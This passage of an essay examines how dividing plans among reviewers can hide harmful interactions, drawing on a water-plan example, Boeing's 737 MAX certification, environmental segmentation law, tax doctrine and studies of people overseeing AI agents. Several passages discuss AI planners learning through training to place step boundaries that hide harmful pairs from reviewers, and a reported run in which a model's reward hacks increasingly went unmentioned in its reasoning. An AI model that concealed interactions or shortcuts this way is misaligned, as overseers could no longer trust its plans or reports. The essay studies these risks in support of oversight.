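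Many of the engineers had changed jobs by the time repair records were available, so the team couldn't rely on a survey. According to Reliable Plant, a trade publication, the team reconstructed who had communicated with whom from engineering change orders, which record each design change.

The first results were for the 2005 model year. In an online appendix, Gokpinar and colleagues repeat the analysis for 2006 and find the same association after allowing for earlier warranty repairs, the number of parts and several other factors. The association is modest. A deficit one standard deviation higher goes with about 0.17 more warranty incidents, an increase of about 4 percent on the average of 4.5. Hopp has given a higher estimate of the overall effect. He told Reliable Plant that managers blamed design problems for about 40 percent of quality problems, and that inadequate communication lay behind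 roughly a fifth of design problems.

The deficits were largest in subsystems of medium complexity. Simple subsystems need little coordination, and people pay attention to the most complex ones because they expect trouble there. Similarly, step 9 of the water plan is easy to overlook because it looks like a routine saving.

The engineers in both studies had good reason to want to find the interactions, but an applicant for approval may not. Regulators had to consider that possibility after the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

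### Training a planner on approvals

As the earlier example of 100 plans showed, developers who train a planner on its approved plans also reward the boundaries that hid harmful pairs. This effect can build up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose one task in five requires two steps that are harmful together, whoever plans it. The planner starts out dividing half its plans by department and half by what the steps affect. Dividing by department separates a harmful pair nine times in ten, and dividing by effect separates it one time in ten. Reviewers reject a plan whenever one of them can see both steps of the pair, so they approve 98 percent of the plans divided by department and 82 percent of those divided by effect.

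Now suppose developers train the planner to imitate its approved plans, so that each habit spreads in proportion to its approval rate. After ten rounds, the planner divides 86 percent of its plans by department. The approval rate has risen from 90 to 96 percent, but the share of all submitted plans that contain a harmful pair and still pass has risen from 10 to about 16 percent.

This result assumes that the planner can't avoid the harmful pair. If it can, dropping step 9 will also win approval, and training will reward that too. Which solution the planner learns will depend on which it comes across more often and what it has to give up for each. If it drops step 9, the utility has to find the money somewhere else, but it can move a boundary without giving anything up.

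In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute make a general version of this argument about AI agents that do safety research. They assume that the agents are not scheming, and argue that if developers train them on human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

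Google has published measurements of a similar pressure, though not on plans. They concern *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the frequency of mentions stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure on the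 reasoning caused the rise in unmentioned hacks.

A planner trained on approvals would be under similar pressure, since in both cases training discourages only what a judge can see. But Google's model changed what it wrote about its shortcuts, while a planner would have to change where it put the boundaries between steps. That run didn't involve planning or dividing anything, so its figures can't show whether a planner would learn to do this, or how quickly. The comparison run is mildly encouraging, because the model didn't stop mentioning its shortcuts when nothing penalised its reasoning. Similarly, if someone other than the planner draws the boundaries, approvals can't reward the planner for drawing them badly, though they might still reward it for wording steps in a way that leads others to separate them.

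### When verdicts go wrong together

Each boundary between parts has a reviewer on either side, and either one might notice an interaction across it. Suppose each would miss a given interaction 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4 percent of the time. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from an error in a shared handbook, both miss it about 11 percent of the time. The Washington case involved a similar shared error. The federal lead rule was based on a wrong assumption about which lead compound was in the crust of the pipes, and a second expert who relied on the same assumption would have added little.

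Bowkis and colleagues argue that combining such verdicts as if they were independent can produce false confidence on a large scale. They imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would make a strong case, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, the case is much weaker than it looks, even if every paper is correct about its own results and uncertainty. AI reviewers could make this worse because copies of one model share weights and training data, though human reviewers also share biases.

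Correlation between reviewers' misses can make it less likely that a plan contains any missed fault, but more likely that it contains many. Take a plan of 20 approved units, each with a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that its reviewer missed. If the misses are independent, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one. If they all happen together or not at all, the chance is only 1 percent, but then all 20 units are faulty at once. People who choose a rule for combining verdicts therefore need to know how reviewers' errors are correlated as well as how often reviewers err. They can't recover an interaction that no reviewer considered, whichever rule they choose.

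Dependence among reviewers' errors is hard to detect. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them do. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and writes on a card whether they match, none of the three results alone gives any information about another, but any two determine the third. Someone who compared reviewers' errors two at a time could similarly miss a dependence among three. A Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertainties depend on which, might help. Bowkis and colleagues take this idea from engineers who write safety cases. But someone has to draw the diagram, and it is unlikely to include an assumption that all the reviewers share without noticing.

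## When applicants divide their own projects for approval

A company that needs a certificate or a permit usually writes the documents that its reviewers read, so it has a large say in which facts any one reviewer sees together, whether or not it thinks of this as dividing the project. In some fields the law forbids applicants to split a project to escape review. Aircraft certification relied on the applicant and the regulator to put the pieces together, but Boeing and the FAA did not do this for the 737 MAX.

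### How MCAS changed during certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an updated version of an earlier 737. Its engines differed in size and position from the earlier plane's, which changed how the MAX handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

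On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor set MCAS off shortly after take-off. According to the FAA (2020), each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their trim switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they let go, by a fixed amount, however far the stabiliser had already moved. Repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that the pilots couldn't hold the nose up with the elevator, the surface they move with the control column. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

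Much of what is known about the certification comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when near a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing made this change in Revision D of the software requirements, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. But Boeing had not updated its safety assessment since Revision C, which covered only high speeds, and the team found no documented safety analysis of the later revisions. Boeing also did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension.

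Boeing had a reason for each omission. Its engineers considered high speed the critical case. They assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree. They also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would undo each before the next. An existing analysis of sensor failures covered a case they considered worse, in which one sensor fails and the other gives false readings. Because that case was already catastrophic, they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. Nobody reassessed the milder failure of a single false reading, which MCAS had made far more dangerous.

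The rules for updated aircraft made this easier to miss. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, an applicant must show that each change, and each area the change affects, meets the applicable standards, but it need not reassess the rest. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the earlier 737. They affected MCAS, but MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not require reassessing them. The team recommended extending the rule to areas that affect a change. If MCAS were step 3 of the water plan and the sensors were step 9, no unit would have included step 9.

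### What each FAA group knew

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 people in the organisation to which the FAA had delegated certification work. The FAA initially let this organisation accept about 40 percent of the certification plans and later handed over more. It first kept some documents for itself, including safety documents on MCAS, and then delegated them. The summary of the hazard assessment that the FAA received left out the detailed analysis and some important assumptions, and it arrived too late to influence the design. Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, they would not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

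The Flight Standardization Board, the FAA group that evaluated pilot training for the MAX, knew less. A draft of the pilots' operating manual had described MCAS, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time of Revision D. No formal process ensured that specialists in certification, operations and human factors agreed to the removal. The review team concluded that the board could not properly assess what pilots needed to learn, and would have been "unaware that they had been provided insufficient information".

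FAA staff raised the concern that the many differences between the MAX and the earlier 737 might together call for more than computer-based training, even if no single difference did. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for such an assessment in its earlier projects and that FAA guidance did not require one. The reply addressed the FAA's obligations but not whether the combined differences called for more training. The FAA accepted it on 26 January 2016.

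The team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the process worked for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, system integration and human factors. Nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have asked for a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. The team made this judgment after two crashes, but it rests on a specific fact that the staff could have noticed. MCAS used the stabiliser for a new purpose, to change how the control column felt.

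### Fragmentation and motive

The fragmentation is well established, and much of it has an ordinary explanation. Boeing was amending an existing certificate, so many of its documents were revisions of documents for the earlier 737 and kept the same divisions. The earlier 737 didn't have MCAS, so MCAS had no document of its own and its description ended up in several places.

Claims about motive need separate evidence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who made certification decisions for the FAA, but people can be pressed to finish without planning to conceal anything. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS, including about its use at low speed. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022. A U.S. House committee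 had alleged more broadly in 2020 that commercial pressure, especially the wish to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, led Boeing to play MCAS down. Boeing's admission shows that people withheld information from one group of reviewers, but not that anyone scattered the technical description to hide the link between MCAS and the sensor. Boeing's own analysts seem to have missed how dangerous that link was.

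Boeing benefited, whether or not anyone intended it, from a review that treated the differences between the MAX and its predecessor as small and separate. The company justified exceptions from newer safety rules largely by the similarity of the two aircraft. Omissions that made them look more alike therefore helped Boeing, so its staff had less reason to look for those omissions than for mistakes that would have delayed approval.

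### What changed after the crashes

When Boeing redesigned MCAS, the FAA kept every related approval for itself. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review, which took over 22 months and 60,000 hours.

The FAA also had an outside board examine the work. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes the board's members as experts not routinely involved in certifying the aircraft. The board asked Boeing to start from the functions of the whole aircraft and work down, then check the result against its analysis of individual failures. In particular, the board wanted evidence that Boeing had considered combined failures of the trim system and the spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift. Boeing also produced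 the integrated safety assessment that MCAS had lacked.

According to the FAA, this broader analysis identified an extremely unlikely computer failure that could move the stabiliser and that pilots would have had to correct quickly. Boeing added a monitor to detect the failure and shut it down. Reviewers knew from the accidents which system to examine, but they did not know about this failure until they looked at the whole function. The analysis also took far more work than the original review, and an agency could not spend 60,000 hours on every function of every aircraft.

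In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information and to report later changes that would materially alter it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had suggested a blunter rule, under which the FAA would refuse any function description spread across several documents. A reviewer could apply that rule without knowing what the scattered description might conceal, but would have to know that the function existed.

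### The rule against segmentation

American environmental law has dealt with divided projects more directly. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before they carry out or approve a major action that will significantly affect the environment. An agency can skip the full statement if a shorter environmental assessment finds no significant effect. NEPA allows agencies to approve harmful projects once they have studied the effects. But a full statement takes time and gives opponents information they can use against the project, so an applicant can gain by dividing a project into pieces that each have insignificant effects. The three 40-kilowatt loads at the water utility passed review in the same way.

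Courts call this *segmentation*, and the rule against it requires an agency to study the pieces together. For decades the details came from regulations that the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978. They treated actions as *connected* if any of the following was true:

- One action automatically triggers another.
- One action cannot go ahead unless another happens before it or at the same time.
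- The actions are interdependent parts of a larger action and depend on it for their justification.

Agencies also had to consider *cumulative* actions, whose effects are significant when added together, and *similar* actions, which share features such as timing or location. To decide whether an agency could review one piece of a project alone, courts asked whether the piece had logical end points and substantial *independent utility*, meaning it would be worth building even if the rest never were. They also asked whether building the piece would close off alternatives or commit federal money to the other pieces. In a 1987 subway case, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit allowed separate review of a short line because the planners had given up the longer one.

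### Four upgrades to one pipeline

In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied these tests to a gas pipeline across Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company was adding wider pipe alongside the eastern half of a line from the 1950s. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for four separate approvals.

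| Upgrade | Stage reached | New pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | approved in May 2010 | about 130 miles |
| Northeast Supply Diversification | application in November 2010 | 6.8 miles |
| Northeast Upgrade | application in March 2011 | 40 miles |
| MPP | application in December 2011 | 7.9 miles |

FERC assessed the Northeast Upgrade without considering the other three upgrades and found that it would have no significant impact. Environmental groups challenged the assessment. By their figures, the Northeast Upgrade alone cleared 265 acres of forest, while the four upgrades together permanently deforested 628 acres.

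FERC replied that each upgrade increased capacity and had its own shipping contracts, and that one end point was no more logical than another. The court answered that by this reasoning the company could have submitted the pipeline in one-mile pieces, or even one-foot pieces. Gas entered at one end and passed through all the new sections before leaving at the other, so no customer used the Northeast Upgrade alone. FERC had relied on an earlier case about widening a highway near Washington, but a section of highway can be useful by itself because drivers join and leave all along its length.

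The upgrades also depended on each other financially. The first added about 130 miles of pipe and 350,000 dekatherms of capacity a day (a dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet of gas). The Northeast Upgrade added 40 miles and 636,000 dekatherms, nearly six times as much per mile, because the earlier work had made further expansion cheap. The company told FERC this when it asked to combine the costs of the two projects in its rates, so the application that FERC reviewed as a stand-alone project contained evidence of the link.

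Tennessee Gas said it had not planned a series of upgrades when it began. The court accepted that this might be true but did not consider it decisive. By the time FERC reviewed the Northeast Upgrade, commenters had pointed out how the upgrades were connected, and FERC had to respond. The court also considered timing, saying that the two upgrades would have looked independent if the company had finished the first a decade earlier.

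The groups won, and in June 2014 the court sent the case back to FERC for further study. By then, the company had built all four upgrades, between 2010 and 2013.

### The case against joint review

Critics of the decision argued that the court had misapplied the rule, and that joint review would further delay an already slow process and make it harder to use the country's natural gas. Joint review does add a burden, because environmental statements for FERC's gas projects can already be very long. The one for a 32-mile pipeline in Tennessee ran to 576 pages, and the one for an export project in Alaska ran to 5,078. Joint review makes them longer still, which brings back the problem that leads people to divide plans in the first place. The specialists who write the chapters of a statement on four projects may each see only part of it.

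In May 2025 the Supreme Court sided with critics of broad review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway in Utah. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* recounts that challengers wanted the federal board that approved the railway to consider extra oil drilling in Utah and Colorado, and refining on the Gulf Coast more than 1,000 miles away. The D.C. Circuit had held that the board should have analysed the refineries' emissions. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the board did not have to consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference on such questions. Justice Kavanaugh complained in his opinion that NEPA had "hindered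 infrastructure development under the guise of just a little more process".

The railway differs from the Delaware Riverkeeper pipeline because nobody had divided one project into a railway, wells and refineries. But the Court also said that judges should defer to the agency even about projects that are interrelated and close in time and place, as long as the line it draws is reasonable and manageable, which comes much closer to covering segmentation.

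### A thousand feet of pipeline

Two decisions later in 2025 showed how far this went. In *Sierra Club and Public Citizen v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit considered a continuous pipeline that would run about 157 miles across Texas and then into Mexico. FERC took jurisdiction over only the last 1,000 feet before and across the border, about a tenth of one percent of the pipeline's American length. It studied the environmental effects of that piece and found them minimal.

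The court agreed that FERC could have taken jurisdiction over the whole pipeline, but held that it was free to leave the rest to Texas. FERC had ended its jurisdiction at about the same distance from the border for three decades, so it had not invented a boundary to suit this applicant. Once it had reasonably declined jurisdiction over the 157 miles, it did not have to study their effects either. Opponents also accused FERC of gerrymandering by defining the border section's purpose so narrowly that only one design could meet it. The court rejected this too, because the section's purpose really was to join two pipelines that FERC did not control.

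Applicants can therefore exploit even a consistent boundary. The opponents suspected that the owner would start with gas from within Texas, which avoids federal review of the longer line, and add gas from other states later. The pipeline companies told the court that it was common to start this way and then switch. The court found no proof of such a plan here and left the question for a future case. Soon after the decision, a commentary on American Legal Blogger advised companies that submitting only part of a project could improve their chances of a narrow review, if FERC could reasonably decline jurisdiction over the rest.

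The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club and Appalachian Voices v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) dealt directly with connected actions. The case concerned a 32-mile pipeline in Tennessee that would supply a new gas-fired power plant. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had agreed to buy all of the pipeline's capacity for 20 years. The two projects look connected under the 1978 definition, since the plant was the justification for the pipeline. But two of the three judges held that the commission did not have to study them together, because it has no authority over power plants. Judge Pillard did not join that part of the opinion. All three agreed that any mistake was harmless, partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority had already studied both projects together in its own statement.

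### The regulations withdrawn

The regulations that defined connected actions no longer exist. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew them through an interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 11 April 2025, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a 2024 D.C. Circuit ruling that the council lacked authority to issue binding regulations, and to a January 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed the council to rescind them. Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so the test for splitting a project can differ from one agency to the next.

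Some of the old rule may survive, because the Supreme Court held in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* in 1976, two years before the regulations, that an agency must consider pending proposals together if their effects on a region would be cumulative or synergistic. FERC had jurisdiction over all four Tennessee Gas upgrades, so the 2025 decisions about pipelines and plants outside its jurisdiction don't settle how a court would decide a similar case today. But challengers would have to persuade a more deferential court without the definition they relied on in 2014.

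### Step transactions in tax law

Tax authorities face the same problem when a taxpayer divides one taxable transaction into several that escape tax. Under the *step transaction doctrine*, American courts can treat formally separate steps as a single transaction. Suppose a mother wants to give her son $76,000, but the law lets her give each person only $19,000 a year without gift-tax consequences. She gives $19,000 to him and $19,000 to each of three friends, who pass it on to him. A court could treat the four payments as one gift of $76,000. Courts use three tests:

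- **Binding commitment.** When the first step happened, was someone already legally bound to take the later ones? This covers the friends if they signed a contract, but not if they merely understood what she wanted.
- **End result.** Did the parties intend from the start to reach a particular result through these steps? Here they did, since the mother wanted her son to have all the money.
- **Mutual interdependence.** Would some steps have been pointless without the others? Gifts to three near strangers would have been. If the three are her closest friends, it is harder to say.

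Meeting one test can be enough, and intentions can decide a case. In two disputes, owners of McDonald's franchises exchanged their restaurants for shares in the company and sold the shares within a year. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), an appeals court treated the exchange and the sale as one transaction because the owners had meant to sell all along. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the Tax Court treated them as separate because it found that the owners had originally meant to keep their shares.

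Asking about intentions works well for people who sign contracts, write letters and can testify. It would be less reliable for an AI planner, because its developers may not be able to tell what it was aiming at, and it may have learned its habits of dividing plans in training without aiming at anything. The approach in Delaware Riverkeeper is easier to apply to an AI planner, since the court looked at how the pieces worked together and did not rely on the company's original plans.

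### Who can see that the parts belong together

All these rules apply only after someone has noticed that the parts are linked. This was easy in the pipeline case, because environmental groups could see from the public filings that the upgrades filled the gaps in a single line, and Pennsylvania's forestry bureau had urged FERC to study the whole corridor. Tax auditors can trace the money, often years later, when the final result is known. Even then the loss can be remedied, because the taxpayer can repay the tax with interest. A reviewer who recognises a dangerous pair of steps only after someone has carried them out may have no comparable remedy.

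The tests also apply mainly to steps that serve a common purpose, but steps without a common purpose can still do harm together. In the water plan, switching to chloramine doesn't trigger the end of phosphate dosing, and either can go ahead without the other. Each also has independent utility, since one reduces byproducts and the other saves money. The pair therefore fails all three tests for connected actions. It also fails all three for step transactions, because nobody is bound to take the second step after the first, nobody wants lead in the water, and neither step would be pointless alone. Only the category of cumulative actions might cover the pair, and to use it a reviewer would already have to know that the two changes together release lead.

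Requiring the applicant to justify its boundaries would partly solve this problem. FERC lost in 2014 largely because it could not give a good reason for where one project ended and the next began, and the judges needed no expertise in pipelines or forests to notice that. The same requirement would also catch careless or arbitrary divisions of an AI system's plan. It would be less effective against a planner that is better at giving reasons than its reviewers are at testing them.

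A reviewer of a superhuman plan may well see that two parts belong together if they share equipment, money or a deadline, provided she or someone else can read the whole plan. The link between MCAS and its sensor was of this kind. An engineer with a full description of MCAS could have asked what would happen if the one sensor it relied on was wrong, without being cleverer than Boeing's engineers. But if the parts are connected through a mechanism that only the planner understands, the reviewer has no grounds for invoking a rule against splitting, even if she can read both steps.

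## Letting the reviewer divide the plan

If a planner gains from misplaced boundaries, an obvious remedy is to let someone else place them. Suppose the water utility submits its twelve steps as a plain list and the reviewer decides which of them to judge together. The utility can then no longer put a boundary between steps 3 and 9. The reviewer doesn't need to know whether the planner would have misplaced a boundary because of deceit, training or carelessness, since the remedy is the same in each case.

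The planner keeps some influence because it still writes the steps. It can put two actions into one step, or describe the end of phosphate dosing as the expiry of a supply contract. If reviewers always group steps by department, the planner can word a step so that it goes to the department where it will attract the least attention.

The bigger problem is that a reviewer who doesn't understand the plan doesn't know which steps belong together, so she may separate steps 3 and 9 by accident. Suppose she divides the twelve steps at random into three units of four. Three of the other eleven steps will be in the same unit as step 3, so there is a 3/11 chance, or 27 percent, that step 9 is one of them, and a 73 percent chance that she separates the pair.

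Whether that is worse than letting the planner divide the plan depends on how far she can trust the planner. Suppose the planner knows about the interaction. With probability *q* it gains from hiding the pair and separates the two steps, and otherwise it keeps them together. Her own division hides the pair 73 percent of the time regardless of the planner's incentives, so she should take over the division only if *q* is above 73 percent. If she knew enough chemistry to cut her own rate to 20 percent, that threshold would fall to 20 percent. This comparison slightly favors the planner, because it ignores the mistakes an honest planner would make. A very capable planner makes the choice harder, because it would divide the plan better than she could if it were honest but hide the pair more reliably if it weren't.

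The reviewer's accidental choices about where to divide the plan have an advantage over the planner's choices because they don't follow the planner's interests. Training won't make them worse unless the planner learns to predict them.

### Iterated amplification

The clearest proposal in AI research for leaving the division to the overseer is *iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described in 2018. It is a way to train a model on questions that are too hard for a person to answer, or even to check. Each round has four stages:

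1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly, without the person's help.

The next round starts with the improved model, which can answer harder subquestions. If the person asks three subquestions each time, then after ten rounds a single answer from the model stands in for a tree that nobody ever writes out, with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom.

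The person chooses the subquestions, or a second model that has learned to imitate how she breaks questions up does, and the model under training answers them. In the 2018 experiments, short hand-written programs took the person's place, and the tasks were computing puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network. The researchers therefore knew a good way to divide each task before they started. The results show that training can work when the division is good, but not that people can find a good division for a plan they don't understand.

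An overseer who wants to know whether the water plan is safe can ask subquestions that don't match the parts of the plan. She could ask what the water will contain after all twelve steps, and then what such water does to old pipes. The first question covers steps 3 and 9 together, and she can think of it without knowing anything about lead. Asking separately about treatment, construction and operating costs would hide the lead as thoroughly as the utility's division does.

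Even a sensible division may contain questions that the model can't answer. For example, quick tests show that RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, has factors, but nobody has announced what they are. Suppose an overseer who doesn't know these tests asks whether there is a factor below some large number X, and then whether there is one at X or above. Her two questions cover every possible factor, but a model that can't factor the number won't find one in either range. If it answers no both times, at least one answer is wrong, and neither the model nor the overseer can tell which.

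The same thing could happen with the water plan. A careful overseer could ask a separate question about each of the 66 pairs of steps, so that no pair is split between two units. But if the model hasn't learned what chloramine does to old lead pipes, it will wrongly classify steps 3 and 9 as harmless together, and this answer will look just like the 65 correct ones.

A tree that contains such a question may look the same from the top as a sound one. If just one of the 59,049 bottom questions has a wrong answer, someone who checks 100 of them at random has about a 0.2 percent chance of finding it. She could unpack and check the whole tree, but amplification was meant to save her that work. Researchers who study debate between AI systems have a similar problem with obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion rests on many plausible steps and nobody can find the bad one.

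A division can also omit the question that matters most. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini break 191 difficult questions into about nine subtasks each. People answered the subtasks on which the model was unsure, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching the web, but it did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. For those questions, the model had written subtasks about the topics of the conversations. If an AI system in a conversation was giving gardening advice, people got subtasks about gardening, and none were about whether the system was behaving suspiciously.

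The 191 questions came from eight datasets, so each dataset's figure is based on few questions. The model also wrote the subtasks, whereas under iterated amplification an overseer would write them. A person trying to detect deception would probably have kept that goal in mind while writing them, which is a real argument for giving her that task.

### Reviewing a code change in two parts

Software teams face a small version of this choice when a programmer submits a change that does two things at once. Reviewers can read the change whole, or someone can split it first. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches with 28 developers, some professionals and some graduate students. The change covered about 100 lines in seven files of a 3,000-line Pac-Man game. It gave one of the enemies new behaviour and reorganised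 some code that all the enemies shared, and the researchers planted three defects in it. Fourteen developers reviewed the change as a single submission, and the other fourteen reviewed it as two, one for each purpose.

| | Whole | Two parts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
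| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Splitting the change reduced false alarms but made no clear difference to the number of defects found. Screen recordings suggest that false alarms fell because developers who reviewed the two parts spent more effort looking up the surrounding code, which made them less likely to mistake correct code for a fault. For example, one developer who reviewed the whole change objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too.

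With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on defects in either direction. The result for false alarms is also less secure than its p-value suggests, because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The experiment has a more important limit for plan review. The researchers, who knew exactly what the change did, divided it themselves. Each developer in the second group then reviewed both parts and could open the rest of the program at any time, whereas a boundary in a divided plan hides the other side from the reviewer. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about whether a good division makes reading easier, but little about what a reviewer loses when she sees only one part, or about how well she would divide a change she didn't understand.

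### People reviewing the plans of AI agents

Several recent studies gave people some control over an AI agent's plan or over how its work was shown to them, but none asked them to divide a plan from scratch.

The largest of these studies, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote the plan and so set the size of the steps. About half the participants (121) could add, delete, reword or split steps before the agent carried out the plan, though the paper describes no button for merging two. Of these 121 people, 104 edited at least one plan. Between them they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times.

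In one task, letting people edit the plan helped them correct a step that contained too much, but most of them still got the wrong result. The user wanted two currency transactions, and the agent's plan put both into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, as a tutorial had told the participants, so it dropped one of the transactions. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, nobody got the right result. Among those who could, 10 percent did if the agent then ran by itself, and 13 percent did if they also supervised it.

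The same tools did harm when the agent's plan was already right. In the three tasks where it was, average plan quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale after people edited the plans. In the task of changing an alarm, the success rate fell from 95 to 75 percent among people who left the agent to run by itself. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that made simple mistakes. With a better planner, people would have fewer mistakes to fix but might have just as many chances to make a good plan worse.

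Professional tools for reviewing plans offer more ways to object. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents one built for programmers who delegate work to coding agents. The agent writes a plan in phases and lists its assumptions, and the programmer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or edit the text. Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. They made 83 requests, questions or comments with Waypoint and 54 without it. With Waypoint, more of these concerned what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer concerned the layout of the plan. But the developers edited the text directly only twice. They mostly kept the agent's phases and commented on what was in them.

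This closer review took an average of 18.0 minutes per plan, including revisions, compared with 8.2 minutes in the ordinary mode. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. The study can't show whether Waypoint helps people catch more errors, because Felder and colleagues didn't plant any in the plans, and when agents later carried out all 32 plans, every result passed the tests of required behaviour.

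Microsoft researchers also found a gap between confidence and accuracy when people checked work that an agent had already finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, using an agent that browses the web. The agent set the steps, and the researchers decided how to summarise them. The second study compared summaries that grouped the agent's work in different ways. One was a flowchart of what the agent had done. Another listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart and 65 percent with the list. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the process looked reasonable. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so some of the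 difference may reflect how hard the tasks were.

The list of requirements resembles a division that a reviewer might choose. It starts from what she needs to know and gathers evidence from anywhere in the record, whereas a flowchart follows the agent's order. For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list and compared it with the existing one, which showed every step. People could not change the steps in either display. They judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 percent with the old one. The detailed figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole difference came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old one. They took about 230 seconds to spot an error with the new display and 271 with the old. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgment with the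 new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than with the old, at 3.6.

A computer can also choose when people check an agent's work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to decide after which steps an agent should stop and ask for confirmation. Frequent checks take time, but an early mistake spoils more of the later work when checks are rare. The model uses the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time needed to check steps, find mistakes and redo work to pick the stopping points that minimise the expected total time. In a worked example with five steps, a user who has just checked step 2 checks again after step 3 and then after step 5.

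The researchers tried this on 48 people, using simulated tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The participants chose neither the steps nor the stopping points. Tasks took 13.5 percent less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The checks saved about 29 percent of the time when the agent made its mistake early, but added 4.5 percent when it made its mistake late. The study measured completion time and doesn't show whether participants caught more errors.

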